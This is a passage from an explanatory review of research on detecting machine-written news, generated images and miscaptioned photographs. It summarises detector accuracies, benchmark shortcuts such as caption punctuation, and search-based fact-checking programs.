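The size of the gap depends on the conditions, however. The same generators supplied the pictures for training and testing, so the 99.4% doesn't show how well the detector would do on unfamiliar generators or on fabricated news pictures like those that Yu and colleagues collected. Shen and colleagues don't describe any step to give photographs and generated pictures the same file format, so differences in compression may have helped the detector too. The posts shown in the paper are only a sentence or two long, so a text detector has much less text to analyze than in one of GROVER's articles.

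The test also differs from DIDAN's in that the text detectors received no pictures and the image detectors received no text, so neither could use a mismatch between the two. The results don't show whether checking text against a photograph would catch machine-written articles that the text detectors missed.

Shen and colleagues did use text and pictures together for a different task, judging whether a post was true rather than its origin. Their program was 91.0% accurate with both, 88.8% without the pictures and 64.1% without the text. As with DIDAN, most of the useful evidence was in the words.

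The program's mistakes show that a good match between picture and text proves little. One machine-written post correctly reported that thieves had been taking public taps in Japan's Aichi Prefecture, perhaps to sell the brass, but the program judged it false. Another post, with a generated picture that fitted its text, falsely claimed that a ceramics and glass museum in the Chinese city of Zibo had authorised a popular photo spot, and the program judged it true.

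## Can the machine-written text be detected, and would that show it is false?

Current programs detect nearly all machine-written articles of a few hundred words and rarely flag human-written ones, as long as nobody has disguised the machine's style. They do much worse on texts as short as a caption. Detecting that a text is machine-written doesn't show that it is false, because language models write true and false statements in much the same style, and ordinary newspapers now publish machine-written articles.

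### How programs recognise machine-written text

One method is to train a classifier on texts by people and by language models until it can tell them apart. The commercial detector Pangram works this way. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Pangram's makers attribute its low false positive rate to "hard-negative mining", or repeatedly training the program on human texts that are hard for it to classify.

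The other method measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. When a model writes, it mostly picks words with high probabilities, so a very predictable text is more likely to be machine-written. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, and N is the number of words. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 3.2, as if the model had been choosing among about three equally likely words each time. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.01, the perplexity is about 17.8, which suggests a human writer. GPTZero, another commercial detector, uses perplexity together with "burstiness", how much the predictability varies across a text.

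### GROVER as writer and detector

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced GROVER, the model that later wrote the articles in the NeuralNews collection. They wanted to study machine-written disinformation before it became common. They trained GROVER on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. A user can supply some or all of a website, date, authors and headline, and GROVER writes an article to match. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it wrote an article in the style of the New York Times. It could then generate an author's name and rewrite the headline to fit the article.

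To detect such articles, the researchers trained another copy of GROVER on 5,000 of them and 5,000 human-written ones. It classified 91.6% of new articles correctly when the largest version was used for both writing and detection. The best detector based on another model, GPT-2, reached 70.1%. The paper's abstract gives 73% for the best alternative, but that figure doesn't appear in its detailed results for this comparison. GROVER did far better than the text-only program that Tan and colleagues used on GROVER-written articles a year later.

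GROVER's advantage as a detector depended on its size and on the examples it learned from. A smaller GROVER classified only 79.5% of the largest version's articles correctly. When the largest detector had between 16 and 256 of those articles to learn from, its accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from a smaller GROVER raised it to about 78%.

Zellers and colleagues traced part of the success to how GROVER generates text. If words are sampled from all those the model considers possible, the text drifts further from human language as the article grows. To prevent this, the researchers excluded the least likely words at each step, for instance those that make up the last 4% of the probability. But people do use such words. If human text followed the model's probabilities, the chance that a person would avoid the last 4% for n words in a row would be 0.96ⁿ, which is about 56% for 14 words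 but less than 2% for 100. A long text without any very unlikely words is therefore suspicious, and GROVER is well suited to detecting it because it can calculate which words would have been excluded.

The researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate articles for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 3. Human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 and GROVER's rewritten versions averaged 2.42, but GROVER's imitations of mainstream news scored lower than real mainstream articles. The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the ratings mainly reflect style and don't show that anyone believed the claims.

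### How accurate current detectors are on news

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 300 human-written news articles and on versions written by each of four language models. The articles averaged about 460 words. The last column gives the range across the four models.

| Detector | Human-written news wrongly flagged | Machine-written news missed |
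|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.26% | 0–1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 77.8% | 5.7–14.3% |

These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose each detector's cut-off using the same texts they tested it on. But other tests of commercial detectors gave similar results. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified 99.88% of about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017 as human-written, and Binoculars, a free detector based on perplexity, did so for 99.96%. RoBERTa's failure shows how much the choice of detector matters. It was trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

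General language models now detect machine-written text about as well as specialised programs do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97.3% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Pangram, a specialised program, recognised 96.7% and flagged none of the human texts. A Pangram employee co-wrote this study, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, also ranked Pangram first.

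Some of those texts may have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore added 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, and the leading models' labels matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of them. This is a weaker test, because nobody knew for certain whether a person or a machine had written each article.

Full-length machine-written articles now seem easier to detect than generated pictures, though pictures were once expected to be the easier of the two. The best general model caught only 60.0% of the fabricated news pictures in WildAIGC-Bench. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those pictures had circulated online, often as deliberate deceptions, while most of the machine-written texts came from researchers who hadn't tried to hide that a machine wrote them.

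Machine-written text is harder to detect when it imitates a particular author's style. Epoch AI had three language models write passages of about 500 words in the style of a particular author, with five real passages as examples. The models then wrote plain passages on the same topics from a simple request. The detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed at most 1% of the plain passages, but between 10% and 18% of the imitations. They missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Epoch AI didn't test news, but a forger could easily give a model five articles from a real newspaper.

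### Short texts and captions

The calculation with 0.96ⁿ suggests why short texts are harder to detect, since a person may well write 14 words without an unlikely one. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports a test of three predictability-based detectors on texts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words). At a false positive rate of 5%, the best result was from Binoculars, which detected 59% of machine-written texts at 200 tokens. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the machine-written texts that a detector missed were most often 14 words long.

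Jabarian and Imas found that one trained classifier, Pangram, largely maintained its performance on texts under 50 words, while two others, GPTZero and Originality.ai, were unsuitable for texts that short.

In *MiRAGeNews*, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) tested captions and pictures side by side. They took real captions from the New York Times and asked GPT-4 to turn them into misleading ones that kept all the names. Midjourney, an image generator, then made pictures to match the new captions. This gave them pairs with a generated caption and a generated picture to compare with the newspaper's real pairs.

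Generated pictures were easier to detect than generated captions, at least when the sources were familiar. One detector classified 98.0% of the pictures correctly, and another did so for 83.2% of the captions. Accuracy fell to 77.1% for pictures and 75.5% for captions when the test used pictures from two other generators and real material from the BBC and CNN. This second test favoured the caption detector, because GPT-4 had still written all the generated captions, while the picture generators were new. Even so, the caption detector wrongly flagged about 41% of the genuine BBC and CNN captions as machine-written.

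The researchers also showed the pairs to 112 students on a graduate course in language processing, and report that the students detected 60.3% of the generated images and 53.5% of the generated captions. An appendix says the students caught only 45.8% of the generated pairs, even though suspecting either half counted as catching the pair. These figures can't all be detection rates, so the first two may be overall accuracies. Either way, the students did little better than guessing on the captions.

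When the students did recognise a generated caption, their most common reasons were biased language and unlikely actions, which are as much signs of a dubious story as of machine writing. Every generated caption in the collection was meant to mislead and every human one came from an established news organisation, so neither the students' results nor the detector's can separate machine authorship from falsehood.

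### Why authorship doesn't settle truth

Stylometry, the analysis of writing style, can help expose human liars because people tend to write differently when they deceive. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that a language model's style stays the same whether its statements are true or false. A style detector can therefore find machine-written text, but it can't distinguish a forger's articles from those of an honest writer who uses the same model.

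The researchers tested this with GROVER's detector, retraining it for each task. In one experiment, GROVER generated answers to questions about CNN articles, and people marked each answer as true or false. For example, when asked who had appealed for dialogue in a dispute over Argentine export taxes, it named an opponent of the president instead of the president. In another experiment, the researchers reversed statements in New York Times articles by deleting some uses of "not" and "no" and adding the same number elsewhere.

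| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written texts and texts written entirely by GPT-2 | 94% |
| Human-written articles and articles with about one sentence added by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Human answers and GROVER's answers | 83% |
| GROVER's true answers and its false ones | 71% |
| Original articles and articles with two changed negations | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with ten changed negations | 65% |

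The detector could find a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article, but it was much worse at recognising a false one. Even its 71% accuracy at that task partly reflects answer length, because false answers tended to be longer. A program that used only length scored 56%, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% on false answers of up to ten words.

However, GROVER's false answers were mistakes, and nobody had told it to deceive. A model instructed to mislead may write differently, as GPT-4's biased captions suggest. That difference wouldn't be a reliable sign of falsehood, since a forger can ask for neutral wording.

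More detailed detection still wouldn't show whether a text is false. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its sentences. If someone invents a dam failure and has a language model write the article, the ideas are human and the sentences are the machine's. The same is true when a reporter gives a model notes on a dam that really failed, so even a perfect detector would put both articles in the same category.

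### Machine-written text in ordinary newspapers

The argument matters in practice only if honest publishers use language models, and many now do. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online that summer. Pangram labelled 5.2% as machine-written and another 4.0% as a mixture of human and machine writing.

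The detector Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles as machine-written at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It flagged weather reports most often. In the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, including senators and Nobel laureates. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

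False alarms can't account for much of this. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have written with AI. The exact share is less certain. In a sample, GPTZero's results matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "machine-written" ones, perhaps because the two programs treat mixed articles differently. Pangram Labs employees also helped write this study.

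Machine-written text is even more common on the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) correct for detectors' errors and estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. On the most widely linked sites, the share was 11.6%.

Machine authorship is still a sign that an article may be unreliable. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and found at least one invented claim, such as a false quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of them, compared with five of 100 articles labelled human-written. An editor therefore has good reason to check a flagged article more carefully.

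But the flag would be a poor substitute for checking. Out of 1,000 newspaper articles, Pangram would label about 52 machine-written and 909 human-written. At the rates above, about 21 of the first group and 45 of the second would contain an invented claim. Most articles with such claims would go unflagged, and more than half of the flagged articles would contain none that the researchers could find. These numbers are rough because the samples were small. An invented quotation is also a different problem from an invented event, and the study doesn't show how many of the articles were false in their main point.

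### Judging the story itself

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment with GROVER's answers, two volunteers tried to tell true answers from false ones. They were graded by F1 score, which combines how many false answers someone catches with how often the answers they flag are false. The volunteer who relied on the text alone scored 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other, who could look things up, scored 0.84. There was only one person in each condition, so part of the difference may come from the volunteers themselves.

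A larger experiment suggests that judging a story without looking anything up is still hard. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 110 people at Penn State University used language models to write 252 fake stories. Another 84 people then tried to tell fake stories from real ones without using the internet. They recognised about 60% of the fakes, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o was much better at recognising the real stories, possibly because its training data covered the events.

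Some of the fake stories came with pictures, which allows a small test of the 2020 claim. By majority vote, people recognised nine of the 12 fakes with AI-generated pictures (75.0%), 33 of the 51 with authentic pictures (64.7%), and 66.7% of those without any picture. Tan and colleagues would have expected this pattern, but most of the gap would have disappeared if people had missed one more of the 12 fakes with AI-generated pictures. Google's Gemini also did better on stories with generated pictures when it received the text and picture together, but worse when it received the text first.

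## Can a model tell from the picture and caption alone that they do not belong together?

A model can often detect a mismatch when a photograph shows something other than what its caption describes. It can't reliably detect one when the caption describes the visible scene correctly and only the date, place or name is wrong, as with the 2019 flood photograph. Some programs score above 90% on tests of this task, but in some of those tests the style of the captions gave away the answer, or the false pairs differed from those that deceive people online.

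### Measuring how well a caption fits a picture

Many programs for this task build on CLIP, the network that Ojha and colleagues used to recognise generated pictures. They needed only the half of CLIP that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The other half turns a text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both halves so that a picture's list is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other pictures' captions. The similarity measure, which runs from −1 to 1, is the one that DIDAN applied to words and regions.

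Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and a photograph of a flooded street became [0.8, 0.6]. A caption about a flood with the list [0.6, 0.8] would score 0.96, and a caption about a cricket match with the list [−0.6, 0.8] would score 0. Real lists contain 512 or 768 numbers, and a correct news caption typically scores only about 0.3.

To build a detector, researchers collect matched and mismatched pairs and train a classifier to separate them, using either the similarity score or the lists themselves. Separating them is easy when the mismatches are random. *NewsCLIPpings* reports that when CLIP was given a news caption, the original photograph and four random ones, it picked the original 97.4% of the time.

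A forger usually chooses a photograph that fits the caption. The 2019 photograph with the caption "Main Street under water on Tuesday" would get a high similarity score because it does show a street under water. Replacing "on Tuesday" with "in 2019" would make the caption true but hardly change the score, because the picture may not show the date. A classifier that relies on the score would therefore treat both captions alike.

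### Comparing two captions for one photograph

In *COSMOS*, Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021) gave their program two captions that had appeared with the same photograph on different websites. The program checks whether the captions describe the same part of the picture but have different meanings.

The model learned to connect captions with parts of pictures from 160,000 news photographs, none of them labelled true or false. For each photograph, it found up to ten objects, measured how well each one fitted the caption, and kept the highest score. Training pushed the score for the photograph's own caption above the score for a random caption from another photograph. The researchers had first replaced names with general words, so a caption about Robert "Grizz" Maguire watching smoke in Granby referred instead to a "person" in a "location".

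Given a new photograph with two captions, the program finds the object in the photograph that best fits each caption. A separate language model then scores how similar the captions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If the two objects overlap enough and the captions score below 0.5, the program reports that the photograph is out of context. The program checks the objects as well as the captions because two true captions may differ when one describes the speaker on a stage and the other describes the crowd.

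On 1,700 test photographs, half of them used out of context, the program was 85% accurate. Comparing the captions alone gave 77%. Accuracy was only 74% without the step that replaces names.

The program doesn't determine which caption is false, or whether both are. It also needs a second caption, so someone must already have found the photograph elsewhere. Even then it would probably miss the flood case. "Main Street under water in 2019" and "Main Street under water on Tuesday" describe the same thing in almost the same words, so their similarity would probably be above 0.5.

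*MultiCaption* (2026) presents a newer test of this kind, based on claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in several languages. In one example, false captions in English and Urdu linked a picture of a 2016 incident to an unrelated event in 2023. The models tested performed worse on MultiCaption than on COSMOS.

### Mismatched pairs that look right

Grace Luo, Trevor Darrell and Anna Rohrbach built *NewsCLIPpings* to test programs that receive only one caption. They took photographs and captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, and used software to find a convincing but wrong photograph for each caption. A false pair therefore misleads only by combining a genuine photograph with a genuine caption that doesn't belong to it.

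The software searched in four ways, looking for a photograph that matched the caption's words, one whose own caption was similar, one of the same person on another occasion, or one of a similar scene. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, these searches found photographs of a flood in New York, the president of a Japanese company and a highway in Chile destroyed by an earthquake. The caption and the photograph had to come from stories at least 30 days apart, and the two stories' captions could not share any names, except in the searches for a person.

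The researchers made the test harder in two further ways. They selected pairs so that in half the cases CLIP rated the wrong photograph as fitting the caption at least as well as the original. Without further training, CLIP would therefore pick the original only half the time. They also used every caption twice, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one. This prevents the text-only shortcut found in TamperedNews, because a program that reads only the caption must give the same answer both times and so can't beat 50%.

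The table shows how often people and CLIP were right. The people judged a sample of 200 pairs without a search engine. The researchers trained CLIP for the task, first on a set with equal numbers of pairs from each kind of search and then on all the training pairs.

| | All pairs | Original pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.6% | 96.2% | 35.0% |
| CLIP, trained on the balanced set | 60.2% | 70.1% | 50.4% |
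| CLIP, trained on all pairs | 66.1% | 75.7% | 56.5% |

People accepted about two thirds of the mismatched pairs, perhaps partly because they were asked whether the image "could" belong to the caption, and a well-chosen wrong photograph often could. Five people judged each pair, and all five were wrong about 31 of the 100 mismatched pairs. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of those 31 could be solved with more knowledge of the people and circumstances involved. People were right 76.0% of the time when they felt no need for a search engine, and 58.9% when they thought one would help.

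CLIP can detect some mismatches from the picture and caption alone. It correctly rejected a photograph of a Germanwings aircraft with a caption about Tigerair Australia, because it could read the logo. But it wrongly accepted a photograph of two people with a caption about marches, although the picture showed no crowd. A missing crowd or person doesn't prove a mismatch, since genuine news captions often mention people who aren't in the picture.

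### Answers from one half of the pair

A program can do well on such a test without comparing the picture with the caption. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) and *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) checked for this by giving programs only the picture or only the caption. The table combines their results with those for NewsCLIPpings. The figures are accuracies, except in the NEPOOC row, which gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false captions. Guessing would score roughly 50%, or 33% on VERITE, which has three possible answers.

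| Test collection | Caption only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 61.8–66.9% |
| VMU-Twitter | 74.7% | 83.7% | 79.7–80.5% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 50% by design | 52.9% | 60.2% |
| VERITE | 43.7% | 34.8% | 52.1% |
| NEPOOC | 94.7% | 49.0% | 94.6% |

On COSMOS and VMU-Twitter, programs did better when given just one of the two, picture or caption, than when given both. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 200 pairs from COSMOS and found that in 41% the picture just illustrated a false claim, such as one about dead people turning up to vote. A program can judge such claims only from the text. These results show that a program can score high on COSMOS without checking a caption against a picture. They don't refute the 85% reported by Aneja and colleagues, because that program compared two captions, while this test used one at a time.

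VMU-Twitter has the opposite problem. Many of its pictures are edited, and its training set has only 410 pictures for more than 16,000 tweets. One program gave the same answer for a picture whether it came with its own tweet or with either of two other tweets.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE to prevent these shortcuts. From each of 338 fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters, they took a photograph and paired it with both the false caption and the true one. They also paired most of the true captions with a misleading photograph of something else. For example, one photograph shows a railway bridge that collapsed in the Murmansk region of Russia in June 2020. The false caption places the collapse in the 2022 war between Russia and Ukraine, and the misleading photograph shows a collapsed bridge in Chile. The researchers also removed words such as "supposedly" and gave true and false captions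 the same sentence structure.

A program must label each picture and caption as a true pair, a swapped photograph (a true caption with the wrong picture) or a false caption. The best program scored 52.1% and recognised only 33.4% of the false captions. The balancing is incomplete because each false caption appears only once and may still have a recognisable style. A program that read only the captions scored 64.8% at separating true from false ones, slightly better than programs that also had the picture. The researchers therefore advise using all three labels.

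In NEPOOC, a collection of pictures with mostly Nepali captions, a model can score well without comparing the two, because the true and false captions are punctuated differently. Each of the 545 pictures appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, so the picture alone can't reveal which caption is true. The captions don't repeat in the same way, and Khatiwada found that 97.8% of the true ones ended in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, compared with 10.8% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used only punctuation and similar features of style scored 92.5%. Removing the punctuation cut the caption-only language model's score from 94.7% to 73.9%, and the score of the model that used both picture and caption from 94.6% to 72.6%.

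Khatiwada also replaced the test pictures with black rectangles or with pictures from other pairs. At most one of the program's 228 answers changed in any run. Although the program was trained with pictures throughout, it had learned to ignore them. This check is easy to run. Without it, or at least a caption-only comparison, a score of 94.6% could be mistaken for evidence that a program understands how a picture and its caption relate.

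### Swapped photographs and false captions

NewsCLIPpings rules out caption-only shortcuts, but a program can still do well on it without checking any facts. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on a single number, the CLIP similarity between picture and caption, and it was 80.7% accurate. Three more complex systems that also used only the picture and caption scored 71%, 77.1% and 81.7%.

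NewsCLIPpings had already used CLIP similarity to remove easy pairs, but with a smaller version of CLIP than the 2024 experiment used. The smaller version probably no longer scored the mismatched pairs lower than the original ones. The larger version still did, with a median similarity of 0.19 for the mismatched pairs and 0.27 for the originals.

The VERITE pairs are a better guide to the flood case. The median similarity was 0.31 for true pairs, 0.24 for swapped photographs and 0.29 for false captions. Someone who writes a false caption for a particular photograph usually describes what it shows, so the similarity stays almost as high as for a true caption.

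Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a classifier that compared each pair with pictures and text from the web. It was 80.5% accurate at separating true pairs from swapped photographs, but only 51.2% accurate at separating them from false captions. It caught 12.4% of the false captions and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the true ones. If a newsroom checked 1,000 photographs, 50 of them with false captions, the classifier would flag about six of the false captions and 96 of the true ones. About 6% of the flagged captions would be false, compared with 5% of all the captions, so the flags would give an editor almost no help in finding the false ones.

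The classifier failed partly because it had never been trained on false captions. Every caption in NewsCLIPpings, its only training data, is a true statement about some event. The program in the 2023 study had trained on artificially made false captions, and it caught more of them, though still only a third. According to *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025), NewsCLIPpings was still the largest test researchers used for this task. A high score on it is weak evidence that a model can detect false captions.

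### Results from 2026

Recent programs use large vision-language models, which encode more knowledge about the world than CLIP. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) combines one of these, Qwen2-VL, with two networks that analyse pictures. The system was trained on 3,500 pairs from DGM4+, a collection in which some captions have a substantially different story from the original and others change a descriptive detail. It reached an F1 score of 0.968 on the collection's validation set, which researchers use to check a program during training. About 60% of the pairs are false, so flagging every pair would score about 0.75.

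The result shows that the system can recognise the kinds of change in this collection, but it may not do as well on other pairs. Prasad and Chakravarthi picked the best of five versions using the same validation set, which tends to raise the score slightly. The labels of the separate test set were not public.

They also don't report how a caption-only program would score. The system already scored 0.944 after seeing each training pair once. They suggest that the underlying models needed little adaptation, but an easy clue in the captions could also explain the score. The program on NEPOOC also nearly reached its final score with a quarter of the training data, which Khatiwada considers consistent with the punctuation clue.

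The system was also supposed to mark the misleading words, but it marked none in 207 of 446 false pairs. Someone checking a caption would then learn that something was probably wrong but not whether to investigate the place, the person or the action.

Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, trained a program to give such explanations. If it finds an inconsistency, it names the type, describes the relevant part of the picture and explains why that part conflicts with the claim. The idea comes from the work of fact-checkers. One of them used knowledge of Nigerian driving rules to expose a generated picture of Muslims praying on a road in Abuja.

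The researchers took 4,406 captioned news photographs and used OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 to change one detail in a copy of each, such as a flag, a uniform, a street sign or the vegetation. They first trained their program, a small vision-language model called MIC, on worked examples, then trained it further by rewarding its answers for correct verdicts and for explanations close to the reference ones.

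MIC reached a macro-F1 of 94.9% when the inserted details had appeared in training and 90.3% when they had not. None of the 11 other programs scored above 64.0%. One of them, SNIFFER, designed for real photographs with misleading captions, scored 46.7%. MIC also named the correct type of inconsistency in 89.8% of the edited pictures with details seen in training.

Blacking out the picture sharply reduced MIC's performance, which was not the case for the program on NEPOOC. Removing the claim also reduced MIC's performance, so it uses both. It may also rely partly on traces of the image generator, because all the inconsistent pictures in training were AI edits and all the consistent ones were photographs. Its performance dropped noticeably on pictures from another generator, although it still beat the other programs. Zeng and colleagues report a further test in which MIC didn't rely solely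 on whether a picture looked generated.

The main limitation of MIC's test for miscaptioned photographs is that it keeps the claim true and alters the picture, the reverse of miscaptioning, so every false pair contains a visible error. The flood photograph has no such error. MIC's abilities would help only if some detail happened to conflict with the false caption, such as bare trees in a photograph supposedly taken in July.

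Recognizing such details also requires the right knowledge. In 20 of the 30 failures the researchers examined, MIC either missed a culturally significant change or attributed something to the wrong country or brand. Its advantage in identifying and explaining inconsistencies was smaller on news from 2026, and the researchers propose adding a search for background facts.

### What the pair does not contain

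Better models should catch more visible contradictions, but some errors can't be detected from the picture and caption alone. Suppose a dam fails on Tuesday and a photographer takes a picture of the flooded street. In another case, the dam holds, but a forger posts a flood photograph from 2019. If the two pictures look the same and have the same caption, a program that receives only the picture and caption can't distinguish the two cases. Any answer it gives will be wrong in one of them, so its balanced accuracy on such examples can't exceed 50%.

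Real photographs usually contain more clues than that. The 2019 picture might show a shop that has since closed, and a model with that information could reject the caption. A model might also have memorized the photograph and its original date from its training data. In both cases the model needs information from outside the picture and caption.

The same limit applies to places and people. A photograph of a burning mansion fits the claim that the mansion belongs to Sean Combs unless the viewer knows what his house looks like. Dave Fanning's photograph fitted a headline about the trial of a "prominent Irish broadcaster" because he is one, and nothing in the picture could show that someone else was on trial. Khatiwada reports that a provincial official in Nepal used photographs of Delhi as evidence of building work in the province. Someone who knows either place might notice, but for a model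 without that knowledge, the photographs would match the caption.

A caption can also be wrong about things that a still photograph doesn't record, such as what caused a flood or what happened before the picture was taken. Comparing the picture with its caption doesn't help when only the accompanying article is false, as in one version of the dam story. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes how later systems make up for the missing information by retrieving related pictures and text from the web to check whether these support the claimed context.

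## What does searching for the photograph's history add?

Earlier copies of a photograph can supply facts that the picture and its caption leave out, such as when and where it was taken. Programs that search the web for these copies do much better on NewsCLIPpings than programs that judge only the picture and caption. Most of that gain disappears on photographs from real fact-checks, mainly because the programs often fail to find the photograph's true history. In one test, a program judged 58.2% of captions correctly when it had to search for the history itself, and 95.9% when the researchers supplied it.

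### How fact-checkers trace a photograph

*"Image, Tell me your story!" Predicting the original meta-context of visual misinformation* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) describes five questions that fact-checkers ask about a picture: whether anyone has used it before, who took it, when, where and why. The first matters most because fact-checkers can often answer the others from earlier copies. They find these copies with reverse image search, in which the user submits a picture instead of words and the search engine returns pages that contain all or part of it. Tonglet and colleagues collected fact-checks from organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan, and 86% of the fact-checks mention this method. In one case, a false caption described a crowded aircraft as an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021. Fact-checkers established that the photograph showed a US plane in the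 Philippines in 2013.

Suppose the dam story appears with the 2019 photograph and the caption "Main Street under water on Tuesday". A fact-checker runs a reverse image search and sorts the results by date. The oldest copy is on a news agency's website, with a 2019 caption about the river flooding. The street is the same in both captions, but the date and cause are different. Any copy from before Tuesday, even on an unrelated blog, would have disproved the date. The agency's caption also explains what the photograph really shows.

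If the search finds nothing, the fact-checker has to work from the scene. They can compare road signs and shopfronts with street imagery to establish the place. Here the comparison would confirm that the town is right, which might make the false story more convincing. The angle of the sun and historical weather records can help with the date. If the picture shows rain but the records show a dry Tuesday, the caption is probably wrong. Cameras often store the date in the file, but most social media platforms remove it from uploaded pictures.

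An older copy of a photograph can disprove its claimed date, but the lack of one doesn't confirm that date. If a photograph is said to show Tuesday's flood, a search may find no earlier copy because the photograph is genuine, or because it was taken in 2019 and never published.

### Searching with the picture and with the caption

*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) describes a program that automates searches for both the photograph and its caption. The program sends the photograph to Google's reverse image search, which returns up to 20 results. It collects the titles of the pages, any captions attached to the photograph, and the names and topics that Google associates with it. The program then searches for the caption's words and collects up to ten pictures. This lets it compare the caption with other texts and the photograph with other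 pictures.

A neural network makes both comparisons, giving more weight to the most relevant results. It also checks whether the caption shares a named entity with each retrieved text, much as DIDAN does with captions and articles, and uses CLIP to compare the photograph with its own caption. The program was 84.7% accurate on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 66.1% for CLIP alone. Both searches helped, since an early version scored 73.5% with all the results, but 62.5% without the retrieved pictures and 57.4% without the retrieved captions.

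The search results helped people too. Eight people judged 100 pairs using the material the program had retrieved, and on average they caught 79.5% of the mismatched pairs. In the original NewsCLIPpings study, people without a search engine caught 35.0%. The two groups judged different pairs and answered differently worded questions, so the search may not explain the whole difference. The participants marked 12.3% of the pairs as hard to verify, and the reverse search had not found the photograph for some of these.

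### How much of the gain comes from the search?

*SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combines two checks. The internal check uses a vision-language model, along with names that Google has linked to the photograph, to find conflicts between the photograph and the caption. The external check uses a language model to assess whether text from pages containing the photograph supports the caption. The language model then combines the two results into a verdict with an explanation. SNIFFER rejected one caption that named the politician Nick Clegg and two colleagues in Oldham, because the photograph showed the tennis player Tim Henman and appeared on pages about the funeral of another player, Elena Baltacha.

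SNIFFER was 88.4% accurate on NewsCLIPpings. The retrieved page text seems to have added almost nothing, because the internal check alone scored 88.2%. But the internal check used names that Google got from a web search for the photograph, and it scored only 83.1% without them. The search therefore added about five points in all.

The external check alone scored 84.5%. It caught 92.9% of the mismatched pairs but wrongly rejected 24.0% of the genuine ones. Qi and colleagues attribute these errors largely to irrelevant search results, since a search may find nothing useful even about a genuine news photograph. The search retrieved text for fewer than 60% of the pairs.

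Searching may be less useful elsewhere than it appears to be on NewsCLIPpings. The dataset's genuine pairs come from four large news organisations, so a search often returns the original article or a closely related one. Papadopoulos and colleagues reached 90.0% with a small classifier that used only six similarity scores between the photograph, its caption, and the best-matching picture and text from the web. Another simple classifier still did well after training on about 710 pairs, 1% of the training set. A program can learn to accept a pair when the search returns near-copies of both the photograph and the caption, and to reject it otherwise.

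Abdelnabi and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. For genuine pairs, they removed search results that were identical to the photograph or caption and came from the same website. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%, and later improvements to the program raised it to the final 84.7%. Exact copies therefore don't explain most of the program's success, although closely related articles could still have helped.

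The shortcut fails on the real-world false captions in VERITE. There, the median similarity between a caption and its best-matching web text was 0.32 for true captions and 0.46 for false ones, the reverse of the pattern in NewsCLIPpings. One likely reason is that web pages repeat a false caption once it has spread, sometimes to debunk it. This reversal helps explain why the same small classifier caught so few of VERITE's false captions.

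### Finding the true context first

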